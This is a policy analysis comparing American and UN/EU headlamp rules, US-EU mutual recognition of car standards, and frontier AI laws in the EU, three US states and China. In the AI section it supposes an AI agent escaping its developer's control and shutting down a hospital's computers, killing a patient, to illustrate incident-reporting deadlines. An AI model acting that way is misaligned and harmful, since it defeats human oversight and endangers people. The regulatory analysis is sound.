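The manufacturers' best objection was about right-hand bends, where an oncoming car can first appear on the right side of the beam. The standard lets an ordinary low beam be brighter on that side, but NHTSA applied the stricter left-side limits to oncoming cars wherever they appeared.

SAE calculated the effect for a bend with a radius of 400 metres. The track limit is 2,160 candela from the two lamps together (0.6 lux × 60²), or 1,080 from each. In the laboratory, each lamp must give between 500 and 2,700 candela in that direction. A legal low beam can therefore be two and a half times as bright as the track test allows.

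Ford found the same problem in practice. The headlamps of a 2021 F-150 met the existing standard, but on right-hand bends they gave 4.4 lux at a distance where the new limit was 1.8 lux. Aiming them three inches lower reduced this to 1.1 lux but cut the low beam's seeing distance on a straight road by 40 per cent. Ford asked for separate, looser limits on right-hand bends.

NHTSA replied that the range from 500 to 1,080 candela was wide enough to design a lamp within. An adaptive system detects where the oncoming car is, so it can tilt the beam down on a bend and return it afterwards. Toyota had worried about lamps mounted high on the vehicle, and NHTSA suggested tilting only the adaptive part of the beam or producing that part from a lower lamp.

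These answers show that manufacturers can meet the limit, but they don't explain why a system should fail for giving the same light as a legal low beam. Ford could sell the F-150 with its ordinary headlamps, yet an adaptive version that reverted to the same low beam would fail on right-hand bends. NHTSA had believed that current low beams would generally pass there, but Ford's readings suggest that at least one does not. SAE's 25 per cent tolerance would have removed this inconsistency, but it would also have allowed a car with a dazzling low beam to have a slightly worse adaptive beam.

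Some of the industry's other evidence was poor. The French supplier Valeo argued that legal low beams would dazzle drivers ahead in the same direction, but NHTSA found that Valeo had used the much stricter limits for oncoming drivers.

### The edge of the dim patch

A transition zone, where most of the laboratory limits do not apply, separates the dim patch from the bright part of the beam. FMVSS 108 allows this zone to be 1 degree wide. Eleven of the twelve petitioners wanted NHTSA to change the width, and seven asked for 4 degrees.

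NHTSA used geometry to defend its 1-degree limit on the transition zone. At 50 metres, a 4-degree zone would be about 3.5 metres wide (50 × tan 4°). If an oncoming car were 50 metres ahead in the next lane, that zone could cover the driver's entire lane, and the standard would guarantee very little light there. A 1-degree zone would be only about 0.9 metres wide.

The manufacturers replied that popular, cheaper systems build the beam from overlapping segments that fade into one another. The supplier North American Lighting said that more than 80 per cent of systems in use were the less complex kind. Toyota said that only expensive systems with many small pixels could meet the 1-degree limit. Valeo added that other lamps would have to dim a much larger area to comply, which would lose much of the benefit.

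NHTSA's argument depends on comparing the transition zone with a full high beam, but a driver without an adaptive system would have only a low beam across the whole road at that moment. The Transportation Safety Equipment Institute, a trade group, suggested that the zone be required to meet at least the low-beam minimums. NHTSA rejected this along with the other requests, without explaining why that much light would be unsafe.

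NHTSA also argued that it may set standards that force technology to improve, that some premium models already met this one, and that adaptive beams were optional anyway. But the last point weakens the case for a demanding standard, because manufacturers can leave adaptive beams out and sell the car with an ordinary low beam. If the equipment were compulsory, they would have to develop better lamps.

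Volkswagen said it knew of no recalls or customer complaints about adaptive beams in other countries. This is weak evidence of safety, because a dazzled driver is unlikely to know what kind of headlamp caused the glare. But NHTSA cited no crashes or complaints from Europe in its reply either.

### Cameras, beam patterns and test tracks

Volkswagen also wanted NHTSA to let systems exceed the glare limits for 0.7 seconds instead of 0.1. NHTSA's tests had recorded too much glare on medium bends, and Volkswagen explained that the other car was outside its camera's detection range. Making the camera more sensitive at the edges would make it less reliable straight ahead. NHTSA answered that the 0.1 seconds allowed for bumps in the road and noise in the measurements, and was never meant to give the system extra time to detect a car.

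Laboratory testing raised a different problem, because a headlamp with many small LEDs can produce an almost unlimited number of patterns. The Japanese supplier Stanley feared having to test them all, and Valeo asked NHTSA to specify eleven set-ups that would cover most cases. NHTSA refused, saying that companies could use simulations or design a system with fewer patterns. This gives manufacturers freedom, but they bear the risk, because under self-certification any pattern NHTSA chooses to test must comply.

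Volkswagen also complained that only five proving grounds had room for the largest bends. NHTSA had a better answer to this complaint, which was that it had run the tests at a track open to manufacturers, and that manufacturers may certify by extrapolating from smaller bends if the method is sound.

### Selling a European system in America

A carmaker that wants to sell a UN-approved system in the United States may have to change the beam in several ways. The bright areas must stay below the American high-beam limit of 75,000 candela, although the UN regulation allows up to 215,000. The dimmed area may be too dark, because some European systems dim below low-beam level, while FMVSS 108 requires at least the low beam's minimum light there. A system with overlapping segments probably needs finer LEDs to sharpen the edges. It may also have to dim or tilt its beam more on right-hand bends.

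BMW told Axios that this takes new hardware and calibration as well as software. Audi's spokesman said that "everyone has to redesign their system". *Audi’s Matrix LED Headlights Are Finally Coming to America* (Feder, 2026) reports that Audi had sold some American cars with the hardware installed but the adaptive function disabled. Matthew Brumbelow of the IIHS thinks the American requirements would probably make a system more complex and less effective.

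Although adaptive headlamps were a new technology, NHTSA applied its existing high-beam and low-beam limits to them, and those limits already differed from the UN's. By 2022, European manufacturers had been building adaptive headlamps for years, so they had a lot to redesign.

Rivian, which had no European system to adapt, designed its headlamps for the American test and retrained its software every two weeks until the headlamps passed every scenario. Its success shows that a company can pass the test, at least if it controls its own software and electronics.

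Governments agreed on a common text for automated driving much earlier. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that WP.29 approved the global technical regulation in June 2026 with American support. NHTSA still has to write its own rule, so the United States could depart from the common text here too.

### What the delay cost

Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many crashes adaptive beams would have prevented. NHTSA decided it could not quantify the benefits of its rule because it did not know how many crashes were relevant or how well the systems would work. It cites an IIHS study that found 29 per cent of road deaths in 2014 happened in the dark on unlit roads. Alcohol and tiredness contributed to many of those deaths, so better headlamps could have prevented only some.

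In 2019, the motoring organisation AAA found that adaptive beams on European cars gave up to 86 per cent more roadway lighting than American low beams. With 86 per cent more light on an object, a driver could see it equally well from about 36 per cent further away, which would be a substantial gain at high speed. That figure was the best case, and systems have changed since.

NHTSA allowed adaptive headlamps in 2022, almost nine years after Toyota petitioned for the change, but most American drivers still do not have them. Rivian sold the first American cars with adaptive beams in 2024. In August 2026, Tesla was the only other manufacturer offering them, on newer cars with suitable hardware. Audi planned to add them to its Q7 and Q9 models later that year, and BMW was working on a system. *Forvia Hella ready to light the night with ADB* (Clonts, 2026) reports that carmakers are finding NHTSA's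 test difficult to pass. Slow rulemaking explains the delay before 2022, but the shortage since then has more to do with what the rule requires.

### NHTSA reopens the standard

In January 2026 NHTSA asked the public which vehicle rules had become outdated. Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' association, replied by asking again for the changes to the adaptive-beam rule that NHTSA had refused in 2024. MEMA (2026), which represents vehicle suppliers, argued that the limits on the transition zone can force a system back to a low beam when it could have kept a partly dimmed high beam. It also asked for laboratory tests as an alternative to the track test. Looser rules would save both groups money, but the IIHS, which does not sell headlamps, shares some of their criticisms.

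On 6 October 2026, NHTSA announced that it would rewrite FMVSS 108 through negotiated rulemaking, which it also used for its 1997 rule on visually aimed headlamps. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Moves to Modernize Outdated Vehicle Lighting Standards* says a committee of up to 18 members will consider glare, headlamp height and aim, automatic high beams and harmonisation with international standards. It doesn't mention adaptive beams by name, but NHTSA's administrator said that current standards keep the latest safety-improving lighting off the road. Less than two years earlier, the agency had defended its transition-zone limit as "appropriately more rigorous" than the rules elsewhere. The announcement cites no new research, so the change probably has more to do with the administration's deregulatory policy and complaints about glare than with new evidence.

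Nominations for the new committee closed on 9 November. The 1990s committee agreed quickly, but it did not change the basic American beam. The new committee has a much broader mandate, and the suppliers and the IIHS have already stated their objections to the present rule.

Congress may also intervene. Kelsall (2026), in *US lawmakers introduce bill targeting blinding headlights*, reports on a bill that would set a strict new limit on headlight brightness. A tighter limit on light towards oncoming drivers could bring American low beams closer to the UN's, but a limit on the whole beam could make adaptive headlamps harder to sell, because they are useful for shining bright light where it won't dazzle anyone.

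## Mutual recognition of car standards in trade agreements

NHTSA and the UN working parties have dealt with headlamps one requirement at a time. Trade negotiators have tried to avoid that slow process by getting the United States and the EU to accept each other's standards for the whole car. Their first attempt, between 2013 and 2016, ended without an agreement. In August 2025 the two sides promised in writing to accept each other's standards, but by December 2026 there was no sign that either had changed its law to do so.

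### What recognition would mean for a car

Under full mutual recognition, a carmaker could sell a car built to American standards unchanged in Germany, or one built to EU standards unchanged in Ohio. This would include the headlamps, so German drivers would face low beams built to the looser American glare limit. American drivers could get lamps that put less light close to the car, but they could also buy the European adaptive beams that fail NHTSA's current test.

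Noble reports in *Here's what reciprocal recognition of U.S., EU vehicle regulations could mean* that some people interpret recognition more narrowly. They expect regulators to accept each other's test results, while carmakers keep adapting their cars to each market.

Full recognition would require new law on both sides. Argus Media's *EU holds line on car CO2 goals ahead of US talks* (2025) notes that the EU would have to amend its legislation. In the United States, a company may not sell a new car that fails a federal safety standard. NHTSA would therefore have to add a European option to each standard, as it did for concealed headlamps, or Congress would have to change the vehicle safety law. NHTSA's procedure calls for comparing safety benefits first. The 1958 agreement would not prevent recognition, because it lets its parties admit other products.

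### The talks of 2013 to 2016

In 2013 the EU and the United States began negotiating a broad trade agreement, the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP). *Briefing* (2015), by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, says the car industry hoped to be one of the biggest winners, mainly because it would no longer have to meet two sets of standards.

ETSC quotes a forecast, published by the Atlantic Council, that an ambitious agreement would raise annual American vehicle exports to the EU by $84.7 billion by 2027, almost 650 per cent above their 2012 level. Slightly more than half of the increase would come from removing barriers other than tariffs. The forecast is hard to believe because the increase alone would equal roughly a fifth of all the goods that the United States exported to the EU in 2025, and many American models are too big for narrow European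 streets and parking spaces.

Estimates of the cost of duplicate standards are more plausible but very rough. Carmakers said in 2013 that accepting equivalent standards could save them hundreds of millions of dollars. Noble reports that adapting a car's lighting, driver-assistance systems, bumpers and other parts can add millions to its development cost. NHTSA's old estimate that Valeo would save $10 million on each headlamp design is of similar size. None of these figures measures how much of the savings would be passed on to buyers.

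The European Commission thought the case for recognition was good, and wrote in a 2014 position paper that there was "little doubt" that the EU and US required broadly comparable levels of safety. It then studied two test cases, seat-belt anchorages and lighting and mirrors. According to ETSC, these studies found that the two sides could treat some standards as equivalent but not others. A third test case concerned crashworthiness, or how well a car protects people in a crash. *TTIP targets automotive safety standard harmonisation*, by the European parts makers' association CLEPA, reports that the Commission and NHTSA were still deciding which areas suited equivalence and which needed a common rule.

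WardsAuto's *U.S.-EU Trade Talks Focus on Vehicle Harmonization* reports that in October 2015 US and EU negotiators discussed recognising each other's braking standards but harmonising those for seat-belt anchorages. Stern, general editor of Driving Vision News, expected American and European lighting rules to stay different for the foreseeable future, but saw some merit in mutual recognition because each set of standards has its own strengths and weaknesses.

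The *EU proposal for an annex on motor vehicles and motor vehicles' parts* (July 2016) would have recognised standards rule by rule, and only where the two sides had established that a rule gave "at least the same level of protection". It also allowed a pair of rules to carry extra technical requirements for exported cars. For example, a lighting deal could have accepted American lamps in Europe if they also met the UN glare limit.

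Each side would have kept its own way of checking compliance. An American car that met an American standard could still have needed European approval before sale, and NHTSA could have kept buying and testing European cars. The EU therefore avoided the conflict between type approval and self-certification, but American companies would have saved less.

The proposal would also have made the 1998 agreement stricter for the EU and the United States. Each would have had to adopt any global technical regulation it voted for, with a suggested deadline of 24 months.

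But the appendix meant to list the equivalent rules contained only a short description of what belonged there. Three years into the talks, the EU had published a careful procedure for recognising standards, but no list of agreed standards. The talks stopped at the end of 2016.

### Comparing crashes on two continents

Carmakers had tried to supply the missing evidence. In 2013 a spokeswoman for the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, an American trade group, said the group wanted to show regulators that the standards were "essentially equivalent". The Alliance sponsored *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles* (Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues, 2015), a study by the University of Michigan, the SAFER research centre at Chalmers University in Sweden, and French and British institutes.

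Comparing injury rates would have been misleading because Americans and Europeans have different kinds of crashes. The researchers therefore built one statistical model of injuries in American cars and another of injuries in European cars. They applied both models to a set of crashes representing the United States, then to a set representing the EU. This let them estimate the injuries that would occur if European cars had American crashes, and vice versa.

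The data came from detailed crash investigations in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, plus a European project covering eight countries. The study looked at front-seat occupants aged 13 or over, in cars from model year 2003 onwards. It counted an injury as serious if it scored at least 3 on a standard medical scale, and it counted deaths as well. For front and side impacts, the model has this form:

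log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₇x₁₇

Here p is the probability of serious injury or death, each x is a feature of the crash or the occupant, such as the change in speed or seat belt use, and each β measures how much that feature matters. The researchers could not pool the raw European records because the data owners restricted sharing. Instead, they scored 193,563 possible models against the European data and kept the one that fitted best.

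*Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles* (Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues, 2018) is a shorter journal version that gives the main results. The intervals below are from both versions.

| Crashes | Risk in US cars | Risk in EU cars | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Chance that the difference is under 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front and side, US crashes | 3.5% | 2.3% | −1.2 (−5.1 to 2.7) | 59% |
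| Front and side, EU crashes | 6.5% | 5.2% | −1.3 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 39% |
| Rollover, US crashes | 7.1% | 12.8% | 5.7 (−6.4 to 17.9) | 17% |
| Rollover, EU crashes | 6.7% | 10.3% | 3.6 (−5.5 to 12.8) | 25% |

European cars probably protected people better in front and side impacts, and American cars probably protected them better in rollovers. But every interval for the difference includes zero, and most also include differences large enough to matter to any regulator.

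The last column shows how hard it is to demonstrate equivalence. The researchers used a margin of two percentage points as an example and said negotiators would have to decide how large a difference to tolerate. Two points is generous when the risk is only 3.5 per cent, because a car with a risk of 5.4 per cent would count as equivalent. Even with that margin, the chance of equivalence was 59 per cent at best.

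### What the study found about headlamps

The 2015 report also includes a headlamp comparison, which the journal version leaves out. It compares pedestrian deaths between 6:00 and 6:59 in darkness and in daylight, for the United States and eight EU countries. The comparison uses the change between summer and winter time, when the same clock hour suddenly becomes lighter or darker while people's routines stay much the same.

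The ratio of deaths in the dark to deaths in the light in the United States was 0.67 times the ratio in the EU. So if darkness tripled the risk to pedestrians in Europe, it would only double it in the United States. Flannagan and colleagues suggest that American headlamps may light pedestrians better, which would fit the earlier measurements of brighter American beams at the edge of the road.

This is interesting but weak evidence. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.41 to 1.11, so there may be no difference. Street lighting and where people walk could also explain part of the result. The analysis leaves out glare, the main objection to the American beam.

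For mirrors, the result favoured the EU rules instead. American rules require a flat mirror on the driver's side, while EU rules also allow curved ones, which show a wider area. The ratio of driver-side to passenger-side lane-change crashes was 24 per cent higher in the United States. The interval was narrow, from 18 to 30 per cent, but the European data came only from Portugal and the UK, and British drivers may overtake differently.

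### Why the study did not settle the matter

The researchers acknowledged limits to their method. Regulations set a minimum, and buyers in one region may choose cars that exceed it by more. Consumer safety ratings, which differ between the two regions, also influence car design. The United States has many more pickups and SUVs, and the researchers recommended studying their effect separately. The injury models covered only people inside the vehicle, so they provided no evidence about the EU's pedestrian protection rules.

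A wide interval around zero also could not prove that the cars were equally safe, because a small or noisy study will often miss a real difference. Justifying recognition required evidence that any difference was acceptably small, and this study did not provide it.

Techdirt's *Auto Industry's Own Study Demolishes Case For Car Safety Harmonization In TAFTA/TTIP* (2015) reports that the industry bodies that sponsored the study never submitted or announced the results. ETSC says the study appeared online without a press release, although the research centre, SAFER, issued one a day after ETSC's briefing, titled *Study comparing of crash risk of EU and US motor-vehicles indicates differences* (2015). The Alliance said it supported the methodology, and the European carmakers' association said it was still confident that the rules could converge.

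Critics also overstated the results. ETSC wrote that a typical European car was 33 per cent safer in common front and side crashes. That is the study's best estimate, but ETSC's briefing omits that American cars did better in rollovers. Techdirt's headline also goes too far, because the study showed only that nobody had shown recognition to be safe, not that it would be dangerous.

### The promises of 2025

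After the TTIP talks, the EU added many requirements that the United States did not. ETSC's *Briefing on risks to the EU vehicle market and road safety* (2025) lists automatic emergency calls from 2018, and speed assistance, lane-keeping assistance and drowsiness warnings for all new cars from July 2024. Mutual recognition would therefore have required the EU to accept more differences in 2024 than in 2016.

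In early 2025 the US government threatened a 25 per cent tariff on European cars. The European Commission said that EU safety standards were not open to negotiation.

Japan reached a deal with the United States first, in July 2025. ETSC's *Joint Statement* (2025), signed with eight other organisations, says Japan would reportedly accept American vehicles unilaterally, without its own safety testing. The statement relied on early reports of the deal, so it is evidence that Japan made a promise, not that it changed its rules.

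Headlamps would be an awkward part of such a deal because Japan drives on the left. The American standard allows low beams to be much brighter on the right, where oncoming drivers are in Japan. If Japan waived its headlamp rules completely, it could admit lamps that give oncoming drivers far more glare than the American standard is meant to allow. The EU would have the same problem in Ireland, Malta and Cyprus.

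In the US Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union Framework* of 21 August 2025, the US and the EU say they "intend to accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards" for cars. The statement gives no date for this recognition and doesn't list the standards. It also drops the condition from the EU's 2016 proposal that the two sides must first establish equal protection.

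### Tariffs changed, but standards did not

The EU eliminated tariffs on American industrial goods even though it had stated only that it "intends" to, so that word alone doesn't explain the problems with mutual recognition. Experts quoted by Noble, though, say the word makes recognition an intention and not a commitment.

| Subject | Joint statement, August 2025 | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
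| EU tariffs on American industrial goods | EU intends to eliminate them | Eliminated under a law adopted in June 2026 |
| US tariffs on European cars | 15 per cent, once the EU formally proposes its tariff cuts | Capped at 15 per cent |
| Car standards | Both sides intend to recognise each other's | Still "working together" in July 2026 |

The United States promised to lower its car tariff, which had been 27.5 per cent, but only after the EU proposed the necessary law. President Trump later told the EU to finish by 4 July 2026. *EU fast-tracks US tariff deal, adds three Trump safeguards* (Huang, 2026) reports that the alternative was a 25 per cent tariff on cars and parts. The European Parliament approved the law on 16 June, and *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the EU's governments adopted it on 25 June.

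Nobody attached a similar deadline to car standards. In April 2026 a Commission spokesperson told WardsAuto that EU approval rules would reflect recognition "once" the two sides had agreed on it, so they had not yet agreed. The European Commission's *The EU-US trade deal*, a status page last updated on 27 July 2026, says the EU has fully implemented its main commitments, but for car standards it mentions only joint work. In August the United States again pressed the EU about non-tariff barriers, but CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026) describes a complaint about laws on companies' supply chains, not about cars.

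NHTSA's October 2026 plan to rewrite FMVSS 108 includes harmonising it with international standards. That could produce a common headlamp rule, but it would not oblige NHTSA to accept a European car that meets European rules.

Sixteen months is not long for changes like these. NHTSA spent about two years on the concealed-headlamp option, even though the two texts it covered were nearly identical. Carrying out the promise may just take longer, but neither side seems to have published a list of standards it would accept.

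### Would weaker cars enter Europe?

Road-safety groups think the EU should abandon its promise to accept US car standards. Transport & Environment's *Accepting US car standards would risk European lives* describes a letter from European cities and more than 75 organisations. It says road deaths since 2010 have fallen by 36 per cent in the EU and risen by 30 per cent in the United States, where pedestrian deaths have risen by 80 per cent.

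Those trends are a poor test of the standards. Most of the newer EU requirements did not apply to all new cars until July 2024, so they cannot explain much of a decline that began in 2010. ETSC accepts that the American increase probably has several causes, including the move to heavier vehicles.

The rules themselves give the groups a much better argument. ETSC's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards* lists EU requirements with no American equivalent, such as pedestrian protection at the front of a car. If the EU recognised American standards in full, a company could sell a car in Europe without that protection. But ETSC notes that the American standard for automatic emergency braking is stricter than the EU's, although it does not apply until September 2029 and faces a court challenge.

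Some American pickups already enter the EU through Individual Vehicle Approval, which lets national authorities approve unusual vehicles one at a time under looser requirements. About 1,800 Ram pickups came in this way in 2019 and nearly 5,200 in 2024, according to ETSC and Transport & Environment's *The car industry's interests are not always Europe's interests*. These imports are a small part of the European market, but they show that some companies will use an easier approval route if they have one.

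Recognition could also affect ordinary cars. BMW and Mercedes build cars in American factories to EU standards and ship them to Europe. Under full recognition, they could leave out equipment that only the EU requires. It is uncertain whether they would, because the cars might then sell less well in Europe and get lower safety ratings.

Carmakers reply that they pay to engineer the same car twice. The European carmakers' association said in 2015 that redesigning cars for the American market "does not add additional safety protection". This is largely right for headlamps, since neither side's low beam is clearly safer. ETSC's overview calls the lighting rules incompatible, but that word is too strong for the low-beam rules.

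The argument for recognition is much weaker for equipment that only one side requires. A car with speed assistance and a softer front end for pedestrians can be legal in both places, so its maker can design it once, and recognition would save money mainly by letting the maker leave that equipment out. Carmakers and safety groups therefore tend to argue about different parts of the car. The case for recognition is strongest for lighting and mirrors, where the standards duplicate each other, and weakest for the newer safety systems that the groups want to protect.

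The American Automotive Policy Council does not want to divide the car up like this. Its president told Noble that the EU must "fully accept" American safety standards, testing and certification. This demand goes well beyond the EU's 2016 offer, which kept European checks and required evidence for each rule.

### Promising recognition before comparing the cars

A regulator that recognises a foreign standard has to trust that the standard protects people about as well as its own does. In the TTIP talks, the EU wanted to establish this before accepting each rule, and the evidence was never good enough to accept a long list of rules. A tariff threat can make a government sign a promise much faster, because its car exporters lose money immediately if it refuses. But the threat provides no evidence that American cars are as safe for pedestrians, so officials still have to establish this when they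 write the law.

Recognizing another country's standards is also harder to undo than cutting tariffs. The EU's new tariff law runs until the end of 2029, and the Commission can suspend the concessions sooner if the United States breaks the deal. If the EU admitted cars built to American standards and later reversed the decision, the cars already admitted would stay on European roads for years.

The vague promise has also caused a dispute. The Commission wants to tighten Individual Vehicle Approval, and its draft left out American safety standards. The American carmakers' council said in a December 2025 letter that this would directly contradict the joint statement. The Commission answered that the reform did not affect its commitment to work towards recognition. Just Auto reports that the US ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, then warned that changes to EU safety rules could jeopardise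 the trade deal if they restricted access for American vehicles.

The United States could press harder by making its car tariff depend on the EU recognizing US car standards by a fixed date, as it did with the EU's tariff cuts. The EU might then change its law without resolving the questions the 2015 study left open.

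## What governments require of frontier AI developers

The car standards that trade negotiators tried to swap specify a product in fine detail, down to the candela. The rules for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, are much looser. They mostly require a developer to assess its model's risks, document how it does so and report what it finds. Almost all let the developer choose the tests and the pass marks. The rules are also new. California's law took effect in January 2026, the European Commission's enforcement powers began in August, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

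A company that offers one model everywhere needs to know whether these rules duplicate each other, differ in strictness, or conflict. Two rules duplicate each other if the same work satisfies both but each requires its own paperwork. If they differ in strictness, the company can satisfy both by following the stricter one. They conflict only if one forbids what the other requires, as with the imaginary lamp that could not meet both North's minimum and South's maximum.

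### What each government asks for

The EU's AI Act requires the most of developers. It puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful. According to the European Commission, providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and mitigate the risks.

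A code of practice fills in the details of the EU's AI Act. Companies that don't sign it must still comply with the Act, but they may show this in other ways (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). According to the European Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed. Signatories must send a report on a model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, before they put the model on the market, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation. They are also expected to bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they have looked for an evaluator without finding one (European Commission, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

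The EU recently postponed another part of the Act, the rules for high-risk AI systems such as software that screens job applicants. These rules will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The duties of frontier developers are separate and already apply.

Three American states have passed very similar laws. California came first with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three apply to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

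These large developers must publish a framework that describes how they identify and limit catastrophic risk. The laws define this as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model might, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

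None of the three laws names a test or sets a score. The developer chooses its own thresholds, and the state can fine it for breaking its own framework or making misleading statements about it. California's wording seems to let a developer use no outside evaluators, because the framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" using them.

Illinois will also require developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls this the only such requirement in any American AI law, although Virginia is studying the idea and two members of Congress have drafted a federal version. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and does not have to test the model. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit by following that framework.

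The US federal government relies on voluntary testing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told agencies to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that these provisions do not authorise a compulsory licence. In August, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that officials had met leading developers but had announced no agreements.

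The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs an older testing programme. It evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

China regulates AI services more than the models behind them. Under its 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a company offering the public a service that could sway opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. Much of the assessment concerns content that the government forbids. Under China's 2024 technical requirements, at least 90 per cent of the answers to a sample of at least 1,000 test questions must be acceptable. No published EU or American rule sets a comparable pass mark.

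| | EU (Act and code) | California, New York, Illinois | US executive order | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models with systemic risk, normally above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above a classified level of hacking ability | Public services that could sway opinion |
| Evaluation | Required, by the developer and usually an outside evaluator | By the developer, under its own framework | Voluntary, by the government | Required before launch, by the provider or a firm it hires |
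| What the developer must publish | Safety summaries, where the risk calls for them | A framework, and a report on each new model | Nothing | The model's name and registration number |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | None | Four hours for major cybersecurity incidents |
| Independent audit | No yearly audit | Illinois only, from 2028 | None | None specific to AI models |
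| Power to stop deployment | Yes | Only for failing to register, in New York and Illinois | None | Yes |

The Illinois details come from the text the state Senate passed. Illinois Senate Republicans (2026) give the same 72-hour deadline in their summary of the signed law.

### One framework, three states

The three state laws are unusually similar. Their definitions of catastrophic risk are nearly identical, and each lists the same ten subjects for the framework. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" these subjects, which is slightly stricter than California's "approaches", but a framework that satisfies New York's law should satisfy all three. The same should be true of the report on each new model, except that Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable.

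A developer therefore has to do the work only once but file it in three states. It sends incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services, and to both the emergency agency and the attorney general in Illinois. New York and Illinois also require a statement of who owns the developer and whom officials can contact, which must be renewed every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Both states charge developers for the cost of running the scheme. None of this is a serious burden for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

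Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in those states anyway. It would take little more for that standard to reach the rest of the world. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that the laws cover any developer whose models people in the three states can use, which includes practically every major developer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that New York limits its law to models developed, deployed or operated in the state, while California's law has no such express limit. This difference matters little for a model on public sale.

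The EU's reporting requirements also overlap with the states'. A developer can use the same evaluation results in its report to the AI Office and in its public report for California. The AI Office must receive its report before the model goes on the market, while the states allow publication on the day of release, so a developer that finishes the work early can meet both deadlines. The AI Office sees the full account and the public may see only a summary, while the states rely mainly on what the developer publishes.

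### Reporting one incident to four governments

Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer learns the facts at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027. A loss of control that causes a death is a "critical safety incident" in all three states.

New York and Illinois give the developer 72 hours to report the incident, until 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March. California gives it 15 days, until 16 March. Deadlines under the EU code range from 2 to 15 days depending on severity (Future of Life Institute, 2025). For a death, the developer has 10 days, until 11 March. If the agent also caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, the developer has two days, until Wednesday 3 March.

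New York is stricter than the EU if the only harm is a death, but the EU is stricter if the agent has also permanently crippled the hospital. If the incident still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours, by Tuesday morning. A developer can meet every deadline by sending its first reports to all four governments on Tuesday.

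Those first reports can be short. The states ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a plain description, and all three let the developer amend the report later. The EU eventually expects much more detail, including the chain of events and the root cause. It also expects updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the problem being resolved.

Reporting deadlines start at different moments, which could matter more than the number of days allowed. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In California, it runs from when the developer discovers the incident, which a company might argue happened later. The EU code also covers incidents that a model is only reasonably suspected of causing, according to ALLAI. A cautious developer will have to report before it is sure.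 In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, act legal notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but doubts whether this will hold in practice.

The governments also disagree about what counts as an incident. If thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the developer would normally have to report it under the state laws only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The EU code requires a report within five days even if nobody is hurt. This difference is much bigger than the one between 72 hours and 15 days, because a state official might never hear of the theft. It is still only a difference in strictness, since no state forbids the developer to tell the EU.

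No single law is the strictest on every point. The EU requires the most evaluation, and only Illinois requires a yearly audit. The states require more public disclosure than the EU, and New York sometimes sets the shorter deadline. California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers, which New York's act does not. A developer that wants one procedure to satisfy all of these laws has to combine the strictest requirements of several.

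### A model that only one threshold catches

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

A training run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations is five times the EU threshold but half the American one. The EU requires the model's developer to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The three states do not require the developer to publish a report on the model, and California and Illinois only encourage it to report incidents.

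Further training can change this, because the states count it along with the original run. If the developer adds 6 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the state laws apply.

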